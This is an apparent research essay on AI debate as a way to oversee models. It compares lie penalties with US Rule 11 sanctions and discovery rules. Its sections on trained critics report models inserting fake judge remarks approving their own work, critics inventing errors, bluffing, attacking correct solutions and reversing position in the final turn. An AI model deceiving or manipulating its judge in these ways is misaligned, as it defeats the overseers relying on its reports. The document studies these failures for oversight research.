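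A heavy lie penalty would do little about this. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is false, and a checker examines five at random. It will examine the false step 2.5% of the time. With L at 5, and a checker that always recognises the false step when it examines it, the debater loses 0.125 on average for the error. If the checker also wrongly penalises 2% of the true steps it examines, an honest debater with an equally long argument loses 0.50 on average, and the dishonest one loses about 0.62. Their average losses differ little, and both debaters have a strong reason to offer fewer steps.

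In the free debates, obfuscated arguments were less clearly useful because a dishonest debater could more easily be ambiguous or change the subject. The structured rules made those tactics less attractive, and the team then encountered obfuscated arguments, which take more work and involve no evasion. Something similar could happen with any rule that addresses only one form of evasion.

### Verified quotations

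Another way to encourage precision is to give debaters something precise they can say without risk. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with quotations. They recruited 19 people, mostly experienced competitive debaters, to argue over difficult questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted real quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word.

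In the earlier inequality, a verified quotation has zero exposure, because the debater can't be wrong about whether the words appear in the text and the checker can't mark them false by mistake. An honest debater can therefore still show the judge something definite, however heavy the lie penalty is. Verifying quotations would also have blocked the invented ones that Kenton and colleagues found.

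The highlighting guarantees only that the quoted words are in the text, so a debater can still leave out the next sentence or misstate what the passage means. Michael and colleagues had judges question a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were right 74% of the time, and the researchers attributed 52% of their errors to experts obscuring the relevant evidence. When two debaters argued in front of the judge, accuracy rose to 84%, even though the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers attributed 46% of the remaining errors to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. An opponent therefore seems to be a good defence against selective quotation, provided that they find the omitted text and show it to the judge.

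The judges had other ways to deal with evasion. Between rounds they could ask questions, tell a debater what it still had to prove, and choose whether to continue. They sometimes ended debates too early. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. The experiment did not test debates without verified quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. With GPT-4 as the debater, debates were no better than sessions with a single expert, but that model is now several generations old.

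Quotations help only where a trusted text exists. In the login page example, a verified quotation of line 42 would prove to the manager that the line exists. A debater would still have to claim that a visitor can or cannot exploit it, and could be penalised for that claim.

### What trained critics learn

Training gives better evidence than these human debates about which tactics the incentives favour. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues used one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both solver and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and voted eight times on each solution. Apart from deductions for length and format, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the rest.

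The solver trained with a critic answered 74.7% of unseen problems correctly at its best, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or the critic and said the solution was sound. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this. An opponent can therefore suppress some kinds of manipulation without any lie penalty.

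The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward for rejection overrode an instruction to act as an "honest broker". It came to rely on pointing out steps that the solver really had skipped or failed to justify, and on picking at ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few.

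The critic's complaints needed only a few votes to be worthwhile. If the critic wins one vote in eight, it earns 0.125, while a concession that convinces the judge earns nothing. A reward based only on the majority vote would give the critic much less for such complaints, but it would also discard information about close cases. A lie penalty would probably not help here, because the complaint that a problem doesn't specify real numbers may well be true even when it has no bearing on the answer.

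The researchers also tried a prompt that told the critic to make the strongest case against the solution. If the critic couldn't find an error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed attention, without admitting that the solution was right. In one published transcript, the solver had correctly solved a problem about two numbers x and y for which x^y = y^x. The critic urged the judge to look carefully at a derivative in the solution and the conclusions drawn from it, but named no error, so there was almost nothing to penalise. In this case the solver had a chance to reply, explained that the derivative was standard, and won the judge's vote. A single transcript can't show how common such criticism was.

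In another version of the experiment, nothing discouraged lying, and the researchers instructed the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first the critic was vague and pedantic about the wording of the problem and often missed obvious errors. Later in training, with a weakened judge, it invented arithmetic mistakes and bluffed frequently. The inequality predicts this shift from vague complaints to precise false ones when L is zero and the judge is easy to fool. By the same reasoning, a penalty for invented mistakes might push the critic back towards vagueness. The researchers didn't test that, and their descriptions of the critic come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, not a count of vague claims.

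Debaters may also earn little reward for being precise and right. Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic that was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict. They used the correct answers to set the reward but did not show them to the critic, and it improved slowly. When they instead rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so its difficulty was in persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. This difficulty makes *a* small for honest debaters in the inequality, so a lower penalty is enough to make them vague.

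The word limits kept the game balanced but lost some nuance. At 150 words, the longest limit, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the judge, although the solver's accuracy held up. In a separate test without a critic, the researchers made the solver present its work in short numbered steps that the judge could check. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps, then fell quickly. Short, definite claims help a judge only if the model can still reason well while producing them.

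Letting the solver reply was more useful. Adding a rebuttal brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to the normal judge's accuracy without one. The solver's rebuttals became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

### Criticism that names no error

The same problem appeared in a more serious form in a second training experiment. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B models to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems. In one version, the proposer answered the criticism and the critic then gave the final reply. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

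After about 50 training steps, this judge began rejecting many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, such as "not sufficient as a proof". It had also learned to agree at first that a solution looked correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. Cross-examination is meant to expose such contradictions, but it can't help a debater who has no turn left to quote them.

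A stronger judge also rejected more correct solutions, though the increase was slower and smaller. The proposer nevertheless kept improving throughout. Wells and colleagues think it still had a reason to give its best solution, even when the judge would probably reject it. They report a single run of each version and advise caution about the improvement.

They say the critic behaves this way because it never gains from being honest in the game and because it speaks last. The critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment, where the judge remained fairly reliable, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation. That experiment's word limits and more capable judge may have made the difference.

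One remedy that Wells and colleagues suggest is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. This is close to the heavy lie penalty discussed here, and its effect would depend on what the proposer can show. A false criticism such as "the third step divides by zero" is easy to disprove, but "the proposal is incomplete" is much harder because people can disagree about how much detail a solution needs. The penalty would therefore do little to deter a critic that already relies on vague criticisms, while a critic that had found a real but subtle error would take a risk by naming it. Their other suggestion, simultaneous final statements, would stop the last-minute reversal without making precise criticism any riskier. They say it is unclear whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or only lead to subtler failures.

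The judge can also reduce what a critic gains from empty criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a more accurate critic was not enough, and that the judge also had to treat the critic's position as a claim to verify instead of summarising it as if it were testimony. A judge that tries to verify "the proposal is incomplete" has to look for the missing step, and may find that there isn't one.

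### Requiring a number

In prover-estimator debate, one side breaks its case into smaller claims and the other must assign each a probability, so it cannot reply vaguely. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models on this protocol, using questions about long stories. According to the abstract, the models exploited weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies, but the detailed results mostly show that the models barely learned anything. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about what capable debaters would do.

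Guan and Hou's experiment illustrates two practical difficulties with forcing a debater to commit. In the sample transcript, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story. A probability near 50% can be an honest admission of ignorance or a way to avoid taking a position, and the judge can't tell which from the number alone. In this case the estimator probably wasn't capable enough. The second difficulty came from the scoring. In a version without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the software recorded an error of zero, the best possible score. Guan and Hou noticed this when they inspected the results. If the same scoring had been used as a reward, it would have taught the estimator not to answer.

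## How lawyers respond to sanctions

U.S. federal courts made the penalty for lawyers who file unfounded papers much harsher in 1983 and softened it in 1993. Researchers surveyed judges and lawyers under both versions. The comparison with AI debate is loose, but a trial lawyer also argues for one side, before a judge who knows less about the facts, against an opponent looking for mistakes.

### The 1983 version of Rule 11

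The penalty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern non-criminal lawsuits in federal courts. The 1983 version required a lawyer to sign every paper filed in a case. By signing, the lawyer certified that they had made a reasonable inquiry and believed the paper was well grounded in fact. They also certified that the paper was supported by existing law or a good-faith argument for changing it, and that its purpose was not harassment or delay. A judge who found a violation had to impose a sanction, which could include paying the other side's legal fees.

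The earlier version of Rule 11 allowed discipline only for wilful violations, and judges hardly ever used it. The 1983 version judged lawyers by what they should have known, so sanctions no longer required bad faith. Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, count three reported cases with sanctions between 1938 and 1976, and 379 between 1983 and 1989.

Unlike a lie penalty, Rule 11 allowed for lawyers who did the research and turned out to be wrong, because it penalised claims made without reasonable grounds. Lawyers could therefore respond safely by doing more research, an option many debaters lack.

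Critics of the 1983 version of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 mainly complained that it led lawyers to drop sound but unusual claims, especially in civil rights cases, and that it produced "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about whether somebody deserved a sanction.

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, investigated both complaints in *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991). It searched the records of 55,328 cases in five districts and surveyed federal trial judges, 564 of whom completed the questionnaire. It estimated that sanctions would come up in 2–3% of cases. Judges in the five districts had imposed 205 sanctions, about one for every 270 cases. The median payment to an opponent ranged from $1,000 to $3,776 across the districts, but the largest payment was $50,000.

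Most sanctions went to the opposing party, and this arrangement would reward accusations in a debate too. Of the judges who answered the question, 95% said that at least some requests for sanctions were groundless, and 31% said that many or most were. Sanctions requests also create work for courts and lawyers. *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992), a smaller study of the federal court in Spokane, Washington, found that 110 requests over seven years had produced 172 briefs, 54 hearings and 19 sanctions.

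Evidence from court files on chilled advocacy is more reassuring. A Federal Judicial Center researcher read the file of every civil rights case that had ended in sanctions in the five districts. In one, a Texas woman challenged a state law that almost automatically postponed cases involving state legislators. Her ex-husband, a legislator, had used it to delay her request to move their children to another county. The judge imposed a $1,500 sanction because her side had missed an earlier decision requiring her to exhaust her options in the state courts first. The researcher concluded that judges had not sanctioned any good-faith argument for changing the law. The sanctioned lawyers had tended to ignore unfavourable precedents, or not to know about them, instead of arguing against them.

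But judges sometimes sanctioned claims that turned out to be right. Of the published appeal decisions that overturned a sanction, 19% did so at least partly for this reason. In the penalty inequality, e stands for this kind of error, where a checker penalises a true claim. The share of such errors among all sanctions must be much lower, since most sanctions never reach a published appeal.

According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Final Report on Rule 11 to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, 80% of judges thought the rule had improved litigation and wanted to keep it, and 72% thought its benefits outweighed the extra work for judges. Only 5% of the 503 judges who answered thought it had impeded the development of the law. These opinions are good evidence about the papers judges read but poor evidence about chilling, because a judge never sees a claim that a lawyer decided not to file.

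### Who the sanctions hit

Sanctions fell mostly on the side that had to make specific claims. A plaintiff starts a lawsuit by filing a complaint, which alleges what the defendant did, and the defendant replies with an answer, which can consist largely of denials. Complaints were the main target of 34–54% of the requests and orders for sanctions in the five districts, compared with 4–5% for answers. Judges also granted 27–36% of the requests against plaintiffs, compared with 5–23% of those against defendants.

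Judges also thought the rule did less to deter groundless denials than groundless factual claims. Some 29% thought it did nothing to discourage such denials, compared with only 10% for factual claims in complaints. One judge said lawyers were not objecting enough to "general denials".

Plaintiffs may have filed weaker papers, so these figures don't prove that the rule was unfair to them. But they suggest a similar imbalance might arise in a debate where one side proposes an answer and the other only criticises it. The proposer has to make the precise claims, so it would receive most of the lie penalties even if both sides were equally honest.

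### What lawyers said they did

The best evidence about claims that never reached a judge comes from a survey that Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Kahn Zemans reported in 1992. Tobias (1994), in *Some Realism About Empiricism*, called it the most comprehensive empirical study of Rule 11. The researchers wrote to 4,496 lawyers with federal cases in 11 districts, and 3,358 replied. Kritzer and Zemans later analysed the 2,421 whose federal practice was in only one of those districts.

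In the previous 12 months, 7.7% of these lawyers had worked on a case in which a judge imposed sanctions. Far more, 29.7%, had done something differently or not at all because they were worried about sanctions that nobody had yet mentioned. And 18.3% had turned down a case, or had advised a client to settle or not to sue, mainly because of Rule 11.

The 29.7% figure combines very different responses. The question's examples included extra research, moving a case to a state court, and "omitting or modifying specific claims or defenses". A lawyer who did extra research and one who dropped a sound claim would both have answered yes. A "modified" claim might have been vaguer or, equally, more accurate.

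Hess's survey in Spokane measured research and lost claims separately. He wrote to all 1,095 lawyers in the county, and 46% replied. The table shows the answers of those who worked mainly in federal or mainly in state courts, where a similar rule applied. The last column gives his comparison figures from a survey in Northern California.

| Reported effect of Rule 11 | Spokane, mainly federal (41 lawyers) | Spokane, mainly state (247 lawyers) | Northern California, federal |
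|---|---|---|---|
| More research into the facts before filing | 71% | 49% | 46% |
| More research into the law before filing | 63% | 45% | 33% |
| Held back a claim or defence that had merit | 23% | 14% | 15% |
| Turned down a case that had merit | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Less willing to argue for extending or changing the law | 11% | 20% | 13% |

Lawyers in every group most often responded by doing more research, but a substantial minority also held back claims they thought were good. The 23% in the Spokane federal group is only nine or ten people. The lawyers were judging the merit of their own claims, so some of the claims they held back may have been weak.

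None of these surveys asked whether lawyers had made their claims vaguer, which is the main worry about AI debaters. Lawyers had some room to be vague, since a federal complaint needs only a "short and plain statement" of the claim. The surveys do show that sanctions can lead lawyers both to research their claims and to withhold them.

### More enforcement, more caution

The Spokane survey also allows a rough comparison of heavier and lighter enforcement. In 1990, federal judges there granted 29% of requests for sanctions, and state judges granted 8%. Lawyers in the federal courts were more likely than those in the state courts to have done extra research and to have held back sound claims. Yet only 38% of the federal lawyers thought the rule had reduced frivolous filings, compared with 49% of the state lawyers. Hess concluded that stricter enforcement did not seem to increase the rule's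 benefits, while reluctance to impose sanctions seemed to reduce some of its harms.

That fits the idea that penalties have a useful range, beyond which they mostly silence honest speakers. It is far from proof, because the two courts hear different kinds of cases and the federal group was small. The state lawyers were also more likely to say they had become less willing to argue for changes in the law, which doesn't fit the pattern.

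Across the larger survey's 11 districts, lawyers also changed course more often where more of them had seen sanctions imposed (a correlation of about 0.6 in the published figures). How often they turned down cases was almost unrelated to how common sanctions were (a correlation of about 0.1). In Northern Mississippi, for example, 29.2% of lawyers had turned down or discouraged a case, the highest share of any district, although sanctions there were about as common as average. Big cities had more Rule 11 activity of most kinds, so the first correlation may partly reflect differences between city and country practice.

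### The 1993 version

In 1993, the courts made sanctions discretionary and limited them to what was needed for deterrence. They also gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a paper before the other side could ask a judge for sanctions, and stopped applying the rule to disputes over the exchange of evidence. They expressly allowed lawyers to allege facts without having evidence yet, as long as they identified those facts as likely to be supported after further investigation.

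This last change gave lawyers a safe way to hedge honestly. A lawyer can still state the fact but has to label it as unproven, so the opponent and the judge know which claim to check. A debater could have a similar option, such as "I expect that line 42 is exploitable, but I haven't seen the library version." *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) found that 79% of plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to keep the change, compared with 45% of defendants' lawyers and 40% of judges. Another 38% of judges wanted to require evidence at the time of filing. Critics thought the change let lawyers file first and investigate later.

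The withdrawal period gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a court filing that the opposing lawyer objects to. It begins when the objecting lawyer sends a formal request for sanctions to the other side, without yet submitting it to the court. If the filing is withdrawn or corrected in time, the request goes no further, although a judge can still raise the matter independently. The committee that drafted the change had noticed that under the 1983 version, lawyers sometimes kept a doubtful claim because dropping it might look like an admission that they had broken the rule. A heavy lie penalty could discourage debaters from correcting themselves for the same reason.

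Disputes over sanctions fell sharply after the change. Yablon (2004), in *Hindsight, Regret, and Safe Harbors in Rule 11 Litigation*, counted federal trial court decisions in which the word "sanctions" appeared near "Rule 11".

| Year | Decisions found |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 547 |
| 1993 | 501 |
| 1994 | 387 |
| 1995 | 334 |
| 2002 | 251 |

This is a crude measure, as Yablon admits, because it includes decisions that merely discuss the rule and misses disputes that never led to a written decision. But a second search showed a similar fall, and research by a Chicago law firm found 34% fewer requests for sanctions in the first year. Removing disputes over the exchange of evidence probably explains little of the drop, since such papers had made up only about 4% of the targets in the Spokane federal court.

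Groundless lawsuits don't seem to have become more common after the rule changed. In the 1995 survey, 68% of judges said the problem was the same as before the change, 14% said it was smaller and 9% said it was larger. Ten years later, Rauma and Willging contacted 400 judges for *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges’ Experiences and Views* (2005), and 278 replied. Of these, 85% regarded groundless lawsuits as a small problem at most, and 87% preferred the current rule. Only 5% wanted to return to the version that 80% of judges had supported in 1991. Judges may favour whichever rule they are used to, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on their earlier approval.

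Some politicians still wanted the harsher version back. A U.S. House report on a 2013 bill argued that making sanctions mandatory and ending the withdrawal period would deter frivolous lawsuits. Hoffman (2011) opposed an earlier, similar bill in *The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011*, arguing that the old version had produced many side disputes and that judges had applied it unevenly.

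These results suggest that the courts could reduce the penalty without losing much deterrence. The results don't show whether lawyers became more precise or brought more good claims, because there was no comparable survey of lawyers afterwards. The courts also made several changes at once, so the lighter penalty may matter less than the withdrawal period.

### Timing and hindsight

Yablon offers an explanation that would also apply to debate. Under the 1983 version, a lawyer could ask for sanctions after winning, so a judge who had just rejected a claim had to decide whether it had ever been reasonable. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and experiments have found that judges do this too. The 21-day period effectively forces opponents to ask for sanctions before the result, because a lawyer can't withdraw a claim the judge has already rejected.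 Judges are then less likely to think a claim was unreasonable just because it lost.

A checker who knows who won a debate might make the same mistake, especially with claims that involve judgement. That would raise e for the losing side and push honest debaters towards vagueness. The protocol can avoid this by hiding the verdict from the checker.

A withdrawal period for debaters is harder to get right. Yablon sorts people who file groundless claims into four types. "Tricksters" know the claim is bad and hope for a settlement, while "Don Quixotes" sue on principle or because they are irrational. Neither is likely to withdraw. "Slackers" failed to do their research, and "gamblers" are trying a long shot. Both may withdraw once the weakness becomes obvious, but only gamblers gain an advantage from being able to.

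A debater trained under such a rule would have good reason to make ten precise claims that it barely believed, retract the ones its opponent challenged, and keep the rest. A small penalty for each retraction would discourage this, as long as it stayed well below the penalty for lying. The structured debates that Barnes and Christiano describe already let debaters concede objections, so adding a retraction step would not require a new kind of protocol.

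### Two cases where evasion escaped punishment

Rule 11 covers written papers, but perjury law, which covers sworn testimony, shows more directly what happens when a penalty applies only to false statements. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the witness was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The lawyer moved on.

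A jury convicted the producer of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means it to mislead. The questioner must notice when an answer doesn't fit the question and ask again. The Court also repeated an old argument, a version of the worry about chilling, that penalties for perjury must not be so severe that they discourage people from testifying.

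This reasoning depends on having a competent questioner with time to follow up. Cross-examination of a saved copy would give a debater that chance, and a written transcript would make the mismatch easier to spot. A single round of statements with a strict word limit would not. (Other legal rules do penalise evasive answers directly.)

Under the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, investors can sue over a half-truth, where what a company leaves out makes its actual statements misleading, but not over a pure omission, where the company says nothing about the subject. The Supreme Court held this unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and an investor sued because the company had not disclosed that an international limit on sulphur in ship fuel threatened demand for that storage. The government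 can still act against some omissions, and companies face stricter duties when they register new shares for sale.

In a debate, a rule against half-truths would penalize the producer's kind of answer, as well as the paltering that an ordinary lie penalty misses. But it could also encourage debaters to stay silent. A debater who mentioned one weakness in the login page would risk a penalty for leaving out the others, while one who never raised the subject would not, so the opponent would have to bring it up.

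### Liability and company forecasts

*The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared companies' earnings forecasts in the United States with those in Canada, where shareholders sued less often. Canadian managers made forecasts more often, more precisely and further ahead. This is what one would expect if the threat of lawsuits made managers vaguer, although the two countries differ in other ways.

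Being sued also seems to make companies disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk studied companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures. After the lawsuits, these companies provided less of the kind of information that could get them sued again.

There is also good evidence that legal risk can make people say more. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of a lawsuit for some companies but not others. Companies made more forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell, and the change was mainly in forecasts of bad news. A likely reason is that shareholders also sue over bad news that comes out late, so an early warning can protect the company. Liability can therefore encourage people to speak if they expect silence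 to be punished too, but a lie penalty alone does not punish a debater for silence.

### Defensive lawyering and trained debaters

Defensive lawyering means choosing a course mainly to avoid sanctions or lawsuits when another would serve the client or the court better. The name follows "defensive medicine", in which doctors order unnecessary tests in case a patient sues. Turning down a sound case for fear of Rule 11 sanctions is a clear example. Extra research is defensive only when it isn't worth the time and money it takes.

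A debater under a heavy lie penalty has a similar motive, but several differences should make the chilling effect weaker. One is that lawyers fear ruin. Suppose a claim would earn a lawyer $2,000 but carries a 2% chance of a $50,000 sanction. The claim is worth making because the average loss is only $1,000, but a lawyer with a small office might reasonably refuse. Training rewards a debater for its average result, so a 2% chance of losing 5 points should deter it no more than a certain loss of 0.1 points. This depends on training working well, which it did not for the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained under their heaviest penalty.

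A lawyer may have to bear a sanction personally, while the client gets most of the benefit of a bold claim, so the lawyer has a reason to be more cautious than the client would like. Two-thirds of the judges who answered the Federal Judicial Center's survey said that requests for sanctions created a conflict of interest between lawyer and client in at least a few cases. An AI debater has no such conflict, because it receives both the reward for winning and the penalty. But it also has no client to push it to make a claim when it is too timid.

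The biggest advantage is probably that a developer can copy a debater. Copies make cross-examination possible, and they let the developer run the same debate under several penalties to see which claims disappear. Nobody can do this with lawyers, so the researchers had to rely on asking them what they had held back.

Other differences should make the effect stronger in AI debaters. Lawyers rarely face sanctions, and many have professional pride, a reputation for candour and habits they learned before the rule existed. A debater may face a checker in every training debate, and its only incentives come from training. If vague claims score even slightly better, training over many thousands of debates can teach it to make them almost everywhere.

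A debater may also be unable to do more research, the lawyers' most common and most useful response. If it can't run a test or look up a source, it can reduce its risk only by changing what it says. Unless the protocol provides a retraction step, it also can't take back a claim after discovering a mistake.

Lawyers can decline a case, but a debater usually has to argue the side it receives, and silence tends to lose. Heavy penalties should therefore produce fewer outright refusals among debaters than they did among lawyers. But a lawyer who declines a case at least leaves the client free to find another lawyer. A debater that has to argue can protect itself only through its wording, which makes vagueness more likely than it was for the lawyers in these surveys.

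## Rules that penalise evasion

Rule 11 penalises unfounded claims, but other federal rules penalise evasion. Most of these rules apply to discovery, the stage before trial when each side must answer the other's questions and hand over documents.

### Four rules from civil procedure

Suppose a thief used the flaw on line 42 to copy customers' records, and one customer sues the company that runs the login page. The complaint alleges that line 42 passed whatever a visitor typed straight to the database. Under Rule 8, as printed in the University of Iowa's *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), the company must admit or deny each allegation. If it does neither, the allegation counts as admitted, unless it concerns the amount of damages. A denial must address the substance of the allegation, and if the company disputes only part of it, it must admit the rest. The company can also reply that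 it doesn't know enough to form a belief about whether the allegation is true, which counts as a denial.

Rule 36 is stricter. It lets the customer ask the company to admit a particular fact, such as that typing a quotation mark in the name box produces a database error. If the company doesn't reply within 30 days, it is treated as having admitted the fact. A reply must admit the fact, specifically deny it, or explain in detail why the company can do neither. The company can say it doesn't know only if it states that it has made a reasonable inquiry and still can't tell from what it knows or can readily find out. That would be hard to claim here, because the test takes a minute. An admission applies only to that lawsuit, and a judge can allow the company to withdraw it.

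Rule 37 treats an evasive or incomplete answer as no answer, so the customer can ask the judge to order a proper one. The customer must first try to settle the matter with the company. Whichever side loses the request normally pays the other's costs of arguing it, unless the loser's position was substantially justified, so a weak accusation of evasion can be expensive. If the company disobeys the order, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established or decide the whole case against it.

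Under another part of Rule 37, if the company refuses to admit something that the customer later proves, it has to pay the customer's costs of proving it. It doesn't have to pay if it had reasonable grounds to think it might win the point, or some other good reason for refusing.

These payments depend on the expense the evasion caused, so they are less likely than a fixed L to far exceed the harm. The rules are also current, as the latest amendments changed only Rules 16 and 26 and added Rule 16.1, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025).

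### Why boilerplate objections survive

A party to a lawsuit can object to a question instead of answering it, and lawyers have long abused this right with boilerplate objections. These are stock phrases, such as "vague, overly broad, unduly burdensome", that lawyers attach to every question, whether or not the phrases apply. Since 1993, the rule on written questions has required lawyers to state their objections "with specificity". A 2015 amendment extended this requirement to document requests and required lawyers to say whether they were withholding anything because of an objection.

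Gensler and Rosenthal (2017) say in *Breaking the Boilerplate Habit in Civil Discovery* that almost all discovery requests and responses still contain boilerplate. Gensler, a law professor, and Rosenthal, a federal judge, base this on their own experience and know of no study that has measured how common it is.

The best available figures come from the Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2019). The 503 lawyers who responded were asked how often parties complied with the 2015 amendment.

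| Requirement | Lawyers who usually represent | Always or usually | No change | Seldom or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give specific grounds for objecting | Plaintiffs | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| | Defendants | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Disclose what is being withheld | Plaintiffs | 11% | 28% | 61% |
| | Defendants | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The answer options cover both how often parties comply and whether anything has changed, so it is hard to know what "no change" means. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have an interest in complaining, because they usually need more documents from the other side. But 42% of the defendants' lawyers agreed that parties seldom or never disclosed what they were withholding. The amendments had made "proportionality" a more prominent ground for objection, and one lawyer wrote that companies had turned it into "their new boilerplate objection to everything".

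Judges have been slow to punish boilerplate objections. In *Fischer v Forrest* (2017), Judge Andrew Peck faced a response with 17 general objections, more than a year after the amendment took effect. He warned that lawyers who did this in future would lose all their objections except those based on privilege, which protects material such as confidential legal advice. Two weeks later, in *Liguria Foods, Inc. v. Griffith Laboratories, Inc*, Bennett (2017) found that boilerplate had broken the rules but imposed no sanction, because the lawyers had followed a common practice and admitted the mistake. He promised "no more warnings". In 2000, he had ordered a lawyer to write an article for a legal journal condemning boilerplate objections.

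Litigants still make boilerplate objections. eDiscovery Today's *Improper Boilerplate Objections Rejected by Court* (2025) describes a Delaware case in which the judge complained that the defendant had "bobbed and weaved" behind general objections. eDiscovery Today's *General or Boilerplate Language* (2026) covers a federal ruling in which a company lost its objections because it had not supported them. EDRM's *“Boilerplate” Objections Are Generally Condemned; Except When They’re Not* (2024) points out that other courts still uphold or excuse such objections. These individual cases don't show whether boilerplate has become more or less common.

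Gensler and Rosenthal attribute the survival of boilerplate objections partly to how discovery works. The two sides exchange questions and answers without a judge, and an objection suspends the duty to answer until somebody complains. Fear also plays a part, because under the rule on written questions, a lawyer who leaves out a ground for objecting normally loses it. A nervous lawyer therefore has reason to include every ground, so a penalty for saying too little can produce meaningless text. Some lawyers also answer "subject to" their objections, which looks cooperative but leaves the other side unsure whether the answer is complete.

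If the only consequence of being caught evading is having to answer properly, evasion is worth trying first. Gensler and Rosenthal therefore want judges to be able to sanction even lawyers who withdraw their objections. They also think consistent enforcement matters more than a few harsh examples. Consistent enforcement should be easier in AI debate, where a checker could read every answer instead of waiting for a complaint, though the checker would still have to recognise evasion.

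### Debate versions of the rules

A developer could adapt these rules to debate and add a reward for informative claims, which has no close legal counterpart.

| Debate rule | What the debater submits | Who decides that it is evasive | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered points count as conceded | "Admit", "deny" or "don't know", with a reason, for each numbered claim by the opponent | Software finds missing replies, and a checker rules on replies that miss the point | The judge takes the claim as true for that debate |
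| Vague claims get their weakest reading | A clarification, once the opponent has pointed out an ambiguous phrase | A checker confirms that the phrase has more than one reasonable reading and that the clarification doesn't settle it | The judge uses the reading that helps the debater least |
| Compulsory answers | Yes, no or a probability | Software checks the format | The debater pays an evasion charge if the answer is missing |
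| Informative claims earn a reward | Precise claims, each linked to a disputed point | Nobody has to, because a program measures how much each claim helped the judge | The debater gains more for more helpful claims |

No published debate experiment appears to have compared any of these rules with a lie penalty, so the following analysis is about incentives. Each rule also gives debaters something new to exploit.

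### Unanswered points

Treating silence as a concession extends the OpenAI rule that judges can accept whatever both debaters agree on. This extension works well against a debater that changes the subject. If the opponent claims that line 42 passes the text in the name box to the database unaltered, and the debater replies by describing who maintains the code, the judge can accept the claim.

A debater can exploit this rule by flooding its opponent with claims. If it makes 30 claims and the opponent has 150 words to reply, the opponent has five words for each, and any claim it doesn't answer is treated as established. Courts can tolerate some false admissions because each side in a lawsuit is responsible for its own case, but a false concession in a debate misleads the judge, and the debate is meant to help the judge find the right answer.

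Federal courts limit each side to 25 written questions for each opposing party, counting separate subparts, unless the judge or the parties agree to more. A debate could similarly limit how many of the opponent's claims a debater must answer in each round, perhaps to three. The limit has to count subparts too, or the opponent will pack ten claims into one sentence. A limit also makes the opponent choose its most important claims, which should help the judge. One plaintiff's lawyer in the Bolch Judicial Institute survey described the opposite habit, wondering whether to ask for twice as much as necessary in the hope of getting enough.

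Two other features of the legal rules would reduce the harm from mistaken concessions. In a lawsuit, a party doesn't concede the amount of damages by failing to deny it. A debate could protect the main question in the same way, so that no debater loses the whole debate by failing to answer one line. A judge can also let a party withdraw an admission if this would help to decide the case on its merits and wouldn't unfairly harm the other side. Debaters could likewise be allowed to withdraw a concession while the opponent still has a turn left to respond.

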